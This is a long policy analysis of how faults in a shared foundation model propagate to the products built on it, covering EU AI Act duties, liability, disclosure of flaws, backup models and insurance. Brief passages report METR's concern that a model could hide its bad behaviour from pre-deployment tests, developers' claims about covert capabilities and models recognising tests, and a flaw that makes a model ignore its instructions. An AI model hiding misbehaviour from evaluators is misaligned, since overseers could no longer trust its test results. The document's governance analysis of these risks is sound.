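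METR found it reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious. OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents, so METR thinks the company would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer problems, because the model could have learned to hide them. METR says that a traditional test before deployment can't show whether a model with a clean result behaves well or hides its bad behaviour. To find out, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

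### Safety cases from the developers

Some developers are moving toward written safety arguments that an outsider could challenge. The Opus 5.5 system card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to a longer argument in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic makes eight main claims there, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

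A numbered claim is much easier to challenge than a general statement that the risk is low. But the claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which readers may interpret differently. The report also predates the release of Opus 5.5, and it deals with models other than Mythos 5 and one it calls Model 2 separately. Anyone applying its conclusion to Opus 5.5 therefore needs to argue that the new model is similar enough, just as the carmaker does before using the controller in a heavier van.

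In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should need a safety case (structured safety documentation) before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

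The guidelines cover measures such as keeping the model in a secure test environment, monitoring it live and storing tamper-proof records of its actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to this kind of training, not to internal or external deployment. A safety case under these guidelines would therefore support a claim that OpenAI can train a model without that model causing harm in the process, but even a perfect one would give the retailer no evidence about its chatbot.

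Thezvi thinks the list is good but doubts that following all of it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count a misalignment incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something misaligned, even if a safeguard stops it. Under a narrower definition, a developer could report few incidents because its safeguards worked, and readers might wrongly attribute the low count to the model.

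In November, OpenAI extended the approach to deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and external release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and reviewers consider whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training because it is less certain how the model will behave. Once people use the model for real work, its alignment and the controls in the surrounding system matter more.

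This is closer to how a railway would argue, because it bases the judgement on what the model can access. OpenAI can make that judgement for its own products, but not for an outside company that connects the same model to a customer database through the API, since only that company knows what its credentials allow.

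## How duties are divided between the model's developer and those who build on it

Neither M's developer nor the retailer has all the facts it needs to judge whether the chatbot is safe. The developer knows how it trained M, what its own tests found and what thousands of customers have complained about, but not the retailer's refund policy. The retailer knows the policy, but it can't inspect M's weights and sees only complaints about its own chatbot. A law or contract can require one side to tell the other what it knows, early enough for the other to act on it. It can also make one side pay for the damage, which gives that side a reason to look for the facts it lacks.

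### What the developer has to tell, and whom

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on how these duties are divided. It calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model" and uses "provider" for whoever puts a model or system on the market under its own name. M's developer is therefore the provider of a model, the CV-screening vendor is the provider of an AI system, and an employer that uses the vendor's tool is a "deployer".

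The European Commission's *Article 53*, the part of the Act on model providers, requires M's developer to keep two sets of documents up to date. The first describes how the developer trained and tested M and includes the evaluation results. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request this set. The second is for companies that intend to build M into a system. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, though the developer can protect its trade secrets.

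*Annex XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents of this second set. They include M's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture, number of weights and licence, the format and maximum size of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The annex doesn't mention evaluation results, error rates or known faults.

Suppose the developer's tests show that M marks down applicants with career gaps. The finding belongs in the documents for the AI Office. The vendor can argue that it needs the finding too, to understand M's limitations. The developer can reply that it has supplied every item on the list. The general wording of Article 53 supports the vendor's argument, but the vendor can't ask for a test result it doesn't know exists.

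The employer has no claim under Article 53, which covers only companies that integrate the model. A vendor that builds on an open model may not have one either. Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to produce either set of documents unless the model is in the Act's "systemic risk" class. The European Commission's *General FAQ* limits this exemption to licences without monetisation.

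Under the Act, a model also covers much more than a single checkpoint. PPC Land (2025) reproduces guidelines in which the Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle, so a new checkpoint from the same developer is usually still the same model in law. The developer must update its documentation when it changes the weights, but Article 53 doesn't require it to warn vendors beforehand.

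### Models with systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk partly as risk that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", which is close to the worry Bommasani and colleagues raised in 2021. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single calculations such as an addition). The European Commission is reviewing that threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

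The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria, listed at artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the model's reach and the tools it can access. The law presumes a high impact through reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use the model. This is the closest the Act comes to measuring shared dependence, but reach is only one of several criteria, and a count of accounts can miss indirect users. If the CV-screening vendor has 5,000 employers as customers, the developer may see only one business user.

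A developer can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the guidelines treat mitigations as a way to manage the risk. That seems right for a rule about capabilities, since somebody may later switch the safeguards off. The guidelines also advise developers who contest the classification to describe the tools they expect the model to use.

*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the extra duties. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 doesn't mention the companies that have built products on the model.

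| What the developer knows | Who is entitled to it under the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| How it trained and tested the model, with evaluation results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Intended tasks, technical format, types of training data | Companies that intend to integrate the model |
| Serious incidents involving a systemic-risk model | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
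| A summary of the training content | Everyone |

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

The safety chapter covers models rather than finished products, but it asks developers to consider the system around the model as far as they can reasonably foresee it, including its architecture, the other software a company may integrate the model into, and the computing power available when the model runs. Developers should test a model with scaffolds and tools like those they expect people to use. A developer that followed this advice would not rely on a chat test to judge how M behaves in a coding agent. The software company would still have to check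 the developer's assumptions against the permissions it gives its agent.

The Code's transparency chapter is somewhat more useful to the CV-screening vendor than Annex XII. A company building on a model can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days. The vendor could ask whether M treats career gaps unfairly, but it would have to think of that question itself.

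### When fine-tuning makes a company responsible for a model

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's article, points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible after somebody fine-tunes a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute (number of calculations) used to train the original.

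Very few companies will reach that level. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Suppose M has 100 billion weights, its developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the CV-screening vendor trains all the weights on 5,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each, three times over. The vendor uses

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10⁷ = 9 × 10¹⁸ operations

The threshold is 10²⁵, about a million times higher.

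Vendors often don't know how much compute the developer used. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, they can then use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other. Freshfields describes the underlying legal test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a convenient substitute for that test because a company can calculate it in advance.

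The one-third threshold is a poor guide to safety, though. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier removed refusals or produced broad misalignment with far less than a third of the original training. The Commission had a reason to set the threshold high, since a low one would have imposed a model developer's paperwork on thousands of small firms. But a vendor that accidentally removes M's refusals may have no duty under these rules to document the change.

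Cursor's Composer 2 is one of the few products that might exceed the compute threshold. eWeek reported that the base model accounted for only a quarter of the total compute. If so, Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as the base model, or nine times the threshold. The Commission would then treat Cursor as a provider if it puts Composer 2 on the EU market. Cursor would have to document only its own changes and new training data. Moonshot would have to document the Kimi K2.5 base model, unless the open-source exemption applied.

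The compute test never applies to the original developer, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

### When a product becomes high-risk

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which include tools for screening job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that buys a general-purpose assistant and starts using it to rank applicants could meet the last condition, and would then take on a provider's duties.

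The assistant's original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system, but it must cooperate with the employer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that the original provider must, where relevant, supply technical documentation, tell the employer about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it access for testing. These duties would close much of the information gap.

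The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A seller of a general-purpose assistant can therefore avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms, and has a good commercial reason to do so. An employer who ignores that sentence and uses the assistant to rank job applicants takes on the legal duties without the information needed to fulfil them. The applicants had no say in this, even if the arrangement is arguably fair to the employer, whom the seller had warned.

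The CV-screening vendor is in a better position because it built its tool on M from the start. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment allows authorities to fine companies that breach these duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

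The written agreement will be hard to arrange for open-weight models. Article 25 exempts many free and open-source components, but it expressly excludes general-purpose models. Moonshot doesn't know everyone who has downloaded Kimi K2.5, so it can hardly negotiate with each of them. A standard licence might serve as the agreement, but one that only grants permission to use the weights wouldn't help a vendor much with testing.

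### The delay to the high-risk duties

The rules for models and the rules for high-risk systems now start at different times. Duties for model providers began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

Most high-risk duties were also due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its preamble explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

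Developers of new models have therefore had to document them since August 2025. The AI Act won't require the CV-screening vendor to test its tool for accuracy, manage its risks or explain its limits to employers until 28 months after that date. Article 25 is also delayed, so the vendor can't yet use it to demand a written agreement from the developer. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to recruitment, but they don't require the developer to send the vendor its test results.

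The gap will last much longer for some tools. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same system. A vendor that launches its tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting the requirements, unless the tool is intended for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030.

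Replacing M with another base model looks like a significant change in design. It is less clear whether there has been such a change if the vendor's software calls an alias and M's developer changes the weights behind it. The vendor hasn't touched its product, but applicants may get different scores. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to stay on an old checkpoint until the developer retires it.

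Supervision is also split. The AI Office supervises foundation models and usually also the systems that developers build on their own models. National authorities supervise most systems built by other companies. If a fault in M affects CV-screening tools in ten countries, ten authorities may each see only part of the problem. They can ask the AI Office to request information from M's developer, but someone must first suspect that the fault lies in the model.

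### Who pays when a component is defective

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, applies after somebody has been hurt. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

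The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective. M would probably count as a component of the products built on it. An injured person could then claim the full amount from either company, and the two could argue later about how to share it. M's developer would have a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product. In the case of the deleted customer records, the developer could argue that the software company should never have given an agent permission to delete them.

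The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Only individuals can claim. It therefore doesn't cover most of what could go wrong in the four places where M runs.

| Where M runs | Likely damage | Does the directive cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst's notebook | Clients lose money on shares | No, the loss is purely financial |
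| Retailer's chatbot | A customer misses a refund | No, the loss is purely financial |
| CV-screening tool | A good applicant is unfairly rejected | No, discrimination alone isn't covered |
| Coding agent | Records disappear | Only if they are private data, such as family photographs |

The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people claim for other kinds of harm, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Those claims still fall under national law, which usually requires claimants to prove fault.

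The directive helps with the information problem in the cases it covers. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage, the court can presume the point shown to be likely. M's developer also remains responsible for defects in updates that it controls. These rules reveal facts only after an injury, but the prospect of paying damages may encourage developers and vendors to exchange information sooner.

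The directive exempts free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside any commercial activity. A vendor that builds an open model released this way into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects and can't recover the damages it pays from a volunteer who published the model.

### State laws and contracts

American state laws on frontier models deal with much larger disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All covered developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, with its intended uses and any restrictions.

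Developers in California must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. Vendors can read the reports that developers publish, but incident reports go to the state. Neither law requires the developer of M to warn the retailer about false refund advice, because the harm falls far short of a catastrophe.

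Contracts govern most everyday failures. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms in 2025 made customers responsible for checking whether the model's answers suited their use. They also limited each company's liability for most claims to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the retailer pays $40,000 a year for M and false refund advice costs it $2 million, it could recover at most $40,000 under such a limit, and perhaps nothing if the terms made it responsible for checking the answers.

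This arrangement can reasonably be defended because the retailer chose the use, can limit what its chatbot promises, and knows how much a mistake would cost. If M's developer had to cover every customer's losses, it would have to charge the analyst for the risks of the coding agent. The argument is weaker for a fault that only the developer could have found, because the retailer then pays for something it could not have prevented, and the developer has less financial reason to look for it. Big customers can negotiate better terms, but small vendors usually have to accept the standard ones.

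These limits apply between the companies. Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can reduce what an injured person may claim.

### Component inventories

Even a developer willing to warn everyone needs a way to reach the makers of products several companies down the chain. Software engineers have a similar problem with shared code. In December 2021, a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging component, became public, and many companies spent weeks finding out which of their products contained Log4j. A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components, makes that search much faster.

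The two main formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP, both now cover AI models. An entry can record a model's name, version, supplier, type, training data, test scores and known limitations, as well as the model it was derived from. If each supplier passed on a complete list, an employer could search its lists for M and find that its chatbot and CV-screening tool both use it.

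For a downloaded model, the entry can include a checksum, a short code calculated from the file. The checksum changes if any weight changes, so it reliably identifies a checkpoint. A vendor that calls M through the developer's service never has the file, so it can record only the name that the developer uses. If that name is an alias, the entry can suddenly become wrong when the developer points the alias to a different checkpoint.

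An inventory's accuracy also depends on the honesty and knowledge of whoever fills it in. Cursor left Kimi K2.5 out of its launch announcement and could have left it out of an inventory too. Even an accurate entry doesn't show whether a fault in the base model survived fine-tuning. SPDX has a field for safety risk with four levels, from low to serious, but a single level for M would be of little use because its risk varies so much between a notebook and an agent.

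Security and purchasing teams are the main users of these lists. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, will require manufacturers to draw one up. The list must cover at least the product's direct components, but manufacturers don't have to publish it, so an employer may have to ask for it in its contract.

### Who warns the others about a flaw

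Suppose a researcher discovers that an odd phrase makes M ignore its instructions. The AI Act may require the developer to report any serious incident to the authorities, but it creates no general duty to tell everyone who builds on M. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer, because since September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report within 24 hours any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and they must also inform affected users. But it covers only security weaknesses in products, which excludes faults such as bad medical advice and will often exclude a model that customers use purely as an online service.

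Security researchers who find a flaw usually practice coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix, often 90 days, and then publish. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this in 2023 after they found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, eventually output text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published in late November.

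The case also shows why the custom doesn't fit models perfectly. A patch for ordinary software normally removes the faulty code. OpenAI could block requests to repeat a word forever, but the memorised text would still be in the weights, where another prompt might extract it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a centre that passes each report to all the companies it may affect. The centre matters because an attack on one model often works on others, and a researcher can't be expected to know every developer and vendor. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes an independent panel to settle disputes about whether a behaviour is a flaw, judging partly by what the developer has documented about the model's purpose.

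One objection is that any language model makes so many mistakes that a centre accepting reports of them all would bury the serious ones. A stricter form, such as one with questions about how often the failure occurs and in which settings, would help, but it would put off some people who find a real flaw by accident.

Secrecy is harder, because a developer can't warn every vendor without a likely leak. If each company that receives an early warning has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with 20 recipients and more than 99.99% with 10,000. The developer could first tell the cloud companies and the few deployers whose agents could do the most damage, add a filter to its own service, and then tell everyone else. Smaller vendors would learn of the flaw last, but those that call the developer's service would already have the filter.

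For a closed model, the developer is clearly best placed to give the warning, since it has the customer list and can often apply a first repair centrally. With open weights, nobody has a full list of users. Hugging Face could notify everyone who recorded the faulty model as a parent, and many vendors could then add a filter or retrain. Publishing the flaw would also help attackers, who could exploit it in any copy whose owner missed the warning or never recorded where the model came from.

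## Backup models, insurance and supervision

A retailer that learns of a flaw in M can switch to another model the same day if it has one ready. Otherwise it may have to shut down its chatbot and hope that insurance covers the loss. Financial supervisors face a larger version of the problem, because thousands of banks and insurers might need a replacement at the same time.

### How a backup model takes over

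A product with a backup model usually has a router, a small program that decides which model receives each request. The retailer's router normally sends customers' questions to M. If M's service returns an error or doesn't reply within ten seconds, the router sends the question to a second model, B. Engineers call this failover. After several failures in a row, the router stops trying M for a few minutes so that customers don't each wait ten seconds. It then sends M an occasional question and switches back once M answers again.

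The switch itself can fail, perhaps because the password for B's service has expired. Let u and v be the shares of time when M and B are unavailable, and s the chance that switching fails. If these events are independent, the chatbot is down for a share of time equal to

u(s + (1 − s)v)

With u = v = 1% and s = 10%, downtime is about 0.11%, compared with 1% for M alone. Nearly all of the remaining downtime comes from failed switches, so the retailer would gain more from testing the switch than from finding a more reliable B. It can test the switch by sending B a small share of ordinary questions every day.

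Which problems a backup solves depends on where it comes from.

| Backup for M | M's developer has an outage | The developer withdraws M | M gives wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M through a cloud company | Usually works | Usually fails, as with Fable 5 | Gives the same wrong answers |
| An older model from the same developer | Usually fails | Works | May share the fault |
| Another developer's model | Works unless both use the same data centre | Works | May share the fault |
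| An open-weight model on the retailer's own computers | Works | Works | May share the fault |

The local copy gives the most independence, but the retailer has to pay for hardware that is idle most of the time. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes and needs 11 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Quantizing the weights to half a byte each reduces that to three chips. A model with 8 billion weights fits on one chip and might be good enough to answer simple questions for a few hours. The retailer also has to supply its own filters, and a government order against using that model would still apply to its copy.

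### Why a product doesn't move unchanged to another model

The retailer's staff wrote version 12 of their system prompt by watching M and correcting its tendencies. If M often gave long answers, they may have told it several times to be brief, and B might respond to the same prompt with answers too short to be useful. Tools cause a similar problem because a router can translate M's format for looking up an order into B's, but it can't make B look up orders in the same situations.

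The CV-screening vendor's problem is that B may score applicants on a different scale from M. Suppose recruiters interview everyone who scores above 80, and M gives such scores to 10% of applicants while B gives them to 30%. If the vendor switches to B during an outage, applicants whom B scores on Tuesday have an advantage over those whom M scored on Monday. The vendor can avoid this by running both models on old applications beforehand and adjusting B's scale. If it has fine-tuned M, it also has to fine-tune B, because an adapter trained for M's weights doesn't work with B's.

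Many products also search documents by meaning, using a model to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Another model's embeddings don't match the stored ones, so a company that might have to replace its embedding model needs a second set, made with the backup model, for all its documents.

The retailer's test results don't apply to B either, because its safety claim names M's checkpoint. Its staff would have to read another 5,000 conversations for B and repeat the work whenever either model changed. Many companies will probably skip this and not learn how B behaves until an outage. HeadTopics' *Bank of England* relays a warning from an expert group at the central bank that firms will probably adopt AI faster than suppliers become easier to replace. The group includes employees of Amazon and Microsoft.

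Backups help much less against wrong answers than against outages because the router needs a signal to switch models. An outage produces an error message, but a false statement about refunds looks like any other reply, so the router passes it on to the customer. The retailer could send every question to both models and compare the answers. That would roughly double its costs, and it would miss many errors if the two models tended to choose the same wrong answer, as Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice tests. A backup is still useful once somebody discovers the fault, because the retailer can then switch to it manually.

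### How failover can overload the second supplier

Suppose supplier A handles 60% of an industry's requests, B 30% and C 10%, and each can handle a quarter more than its normal load. If A fails and half of its traffic moves to B, B receives 60% of the industry's requests but can handle only 37.5%. If B treats all requests alike, three in eight of them fail, including many from companies that never used A.

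Most programs make this worse by automatically resending failed requests. A well-designed program waits longer after each failure and varies the delay at random, so that thousands of programs don't all try again in the same second. B can also protect its regular customers by limiting how much each newcomer may send, but then the backup refuses most requests from A's former customers.

A company can pay B to reserve capacity, but that is expensive for something it rarely needs. Deciding in advance which requests matter most is cheaper. During an outage, the retailer might let B answer only questions about deliveries due that day and leave the rest to its staff. Some people suspected this kind of overload in the September outage, but nobody has confirmed it.

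### One good model or three worse ones

Suppose 300 firms can either all use the best available model, which has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year, or split equally among three models, each with a 3% chance. A fault affects every firm that uses the model, and the three models' faults are independent.

| | All firms use one model | A third of the firms use each model |
| --- | --- | --- |
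| Average number of firms hit per year | 3 | 9 |
| Chance that any firm is hit | 1% | 8.7% |
| Chance that at least 200 firms are hit | 1% | 0.26% |
| Chance that all 300 are hit | 1% | 0.003% |

The single model is better if each firm's loss doesn't depend on what happens to the others. For example, if every firm affected by a fault spends a day correcting letters, the three models cause three times as much work on average as the single model.

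The three models can be better if damage grows faster than the number of firms hit. For example, if a third of banks can't process payments, many customers can use another bank or borrow from a friend, but if no bank can, people may be unable to buy food. Suppose each of the first 100 firms hit adds one unit of damage, and each further firm adds m units. The expected damage is 1 + 2m with one model and about 8.7 + 0.27m with three, so the three models are better if m is above roughly 4.5.

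This result depends heavily on the faults being independent. If one percentage point of each model's 3% comes from a cause that affects all three, such as a mistake in data they were all trained on, then all 300 firms are hit at least 1% of the time. The firms have then tripled their average losses without making the worst case less likely. But if the three models are equally good, dividing the firms among them doesn't raise average losses and makes the worst case much rarer.

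Left to themselves, the firms will probably all choose the best model, because each compares only its own 1% with 3%. The conflict resembles the one between the two hiring firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's analysis. An insurer covering all 300 firms, or a supervisor responsible for them, has more reason to care about the total.

### Why insurers fear many claims from one cause

Insurers use "accumulation" to mean many claims arising from one cause. A property insurer limits it by covering houses in different regions, so that a single storm can't damage them all. Regional spread may not protect an insurer of M's users, because the same fault can affect them on the same day wherever they are.

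A calculation shows why this makes cover expensive. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 10,000 companies, and each company has a 1% chance of a claim in a year. The expected cost is $100 million, or $10,000 per customer, whether or not the claims are linked. EU rules require insurers to be able to survive the worst year in 200. If the claims are independent, such a year brings about 127 of them, so the insurer needs only about $27 million beyond its expected costs. But if all the risk comes from one fault in M that affects every customer, the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion. If investors want 8% a year for putting up the additional $9.9 billion, each customer has to pay nearly $80,000 on top of the $10,000.

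According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich, who leads work on cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, similarly said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error. If each claim were for $400 million, 1,000 of them would total $400 billion. Insured losses from natural disasters worldwide have recently been between $100 billion and $150 billion a year.

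*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) is the broadest independent study of the AI insurance market. It was produced by RAND, a non-profit research organisation that doesn't sell insurance. The study examines AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings with regulators, and identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause losses to accumulate across different types of insurance. An insurer may therefore limit its AI exposure in cyber policies and still face the same customers' losses through policies covering directors or professional mistakes. The study also finds a mismatch between firms' rapid adoption of AI and a fragmented insurance market.

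The incidents RAND examined mostly involved misinformation, and lawsuits mainly concerned intellectual property. This record is therefore a poor basis for pricing insurance against a fault that stops or corrupts thousands of products at once.

### What insurers are excluding

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* describes one possible WR Berkley exclusion that would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, that wording could apply to the retailer even if M had drafted only one sentence of a disputed letter. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

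In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Many American insurers build their policies from its standard forms, so this made exclusions easier to adopt. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Verisk is considering more exclusions, including one for AI agents. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that could use the existing ones. AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically, so having the option is weak evidence that an insurer intends to use it.

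Other insurers still cover AI, with limits. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million. QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act up to 2.5% of a policy's limit, or $250,000 on a $10 million policy. Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could cause simultaneous "widespread" harm. Such a policy might pay if the retailer's chatbot gives false advice because of a mistake in the retailer's own prompt, but not if the same advice results from an update to M that affected thousands of companies. The retailer may have trouble finding out which happened.

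Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes exclusions. In a letter to leading insurers, the head of its brokerage business called exclusions a "backward step" that would increase disputes, and said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh earns its money by arranging cover, so it benefits when cover is available. It also negotiates for the buyers, who would bear the excluded losses.

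The developers themselves have trouble buying enough insurance. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not get as much cover for new AI risks as it might need for litigation. Anthropic was reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. This affects deployers too, because a developer may be able to pay one customer's claim from its own money, but a fault that hits all its customers could exhaust those funds. Some people in the industry have called for the US government to cover extreme AI losses, as it already does in part for terrorism.

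### Policies that don't mention AI

Most existing policies neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and it has been expensive for them before. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and damaged companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion under property policies, and its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, almost six years after the attack.

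*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in July 2026, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is covered silently, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* adds that this exposure was concentrated in four types of policy: cyber, directors' liability, general liability and technology errors.

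There are good reasons to treat the 90% figure with caution. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, so it profits if companies decide that their existing policies are inadequate. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the AIUC study, and both companies would benefit from a larger insurance market. The Wall Street Journal attributes a matching figure to Aon, an insurance broker, but brokers also helped write the study, so the two figures may not be independent. A large share of silent cover means that insurers may end up paying for risks they never priced, but it doesn't imply large losses, which depend on how many claims arrive and how courts read the policies.

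Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports similar concerns from Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers. The broker says that existing policies often don't address false outputs, discrimination by a model or contaminated training data, and that contracts leave much of the cost with deployers. It recommends new insurance products, which it would help to sell.

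### Few confirmed losses so far

Two large insurers published studies in November 2026. Zurich commissioned the first from the University of St. Gallen. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* reports that researchers interviewed 50 experts between July and September. The researchers distinguish concentration risk, where many firms use the same supplier, from correlation risk, where apparently independent models fail for similar reasons. They warn that using several suppliers gives companies a false sense of security, because different systems often have similar data and designs.

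That warning is plausible, but 36 of the 50 people interviewed were managers at Zurich, which sells insurance to companies worried about this risk. Interviews can show what insurers worry about, but not how often models fail together. Kim and colleagues' leaderboard study is better evidence on that point.

IT-Online reports that Allianz Commercial, which insures companies, is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. They include accidents blamed on AI safety systems in vehicles and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. Allianz says such cases could easily cost the whole industry around $100 million. Neither example involves one foundation model harming many customers at once.

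Judging by current claims, AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Yet companies ranked it second in Allianz's 2026 survey of the risks that worry them, up from tenth. Allianz argues that confirmed claims are only a small part of the real total, since insurers may record an AI loss under cyber or product liability. This is probably true to some extent, but the argument also helps sell more insurance, and Allianz doesn't know how large the hidden part is.

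One of Allianz's categories is for losses that AI didn't cause but that grew because a company depended on AI and had no adequate fallback. If M fails for a day and the retailer has nobody to answer its customers, the resulting loss belongs in this category. An insurer can reduce such losses by requiring a tested backup.

Mixides (2026) reports in *Resilience analysis shows AI is strengthening existing cyber attack method* that the cyber insurer Resilience recorded no losses from attack methods specific to AI, such as prompt injection, in its 2026 midyear report. Resilience found that criminals were using AI mainly to improve familiar attacks. It covers only part of the market, but its findings agree with Allianz's figures that the accumulation insurers fear hasn't yet appeared in their claims.

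A lack of losses also makes the risk hard to price. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 study by the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, that tested generative AI against nine standard conditions for insurability. It failed three and had trouble meeting five more. CSIS argues that insurers have become an important regulator of AI in America, because many businesses won't do what they can't insure, but that insurers currently regulate by refusing cover instead of setting standards.

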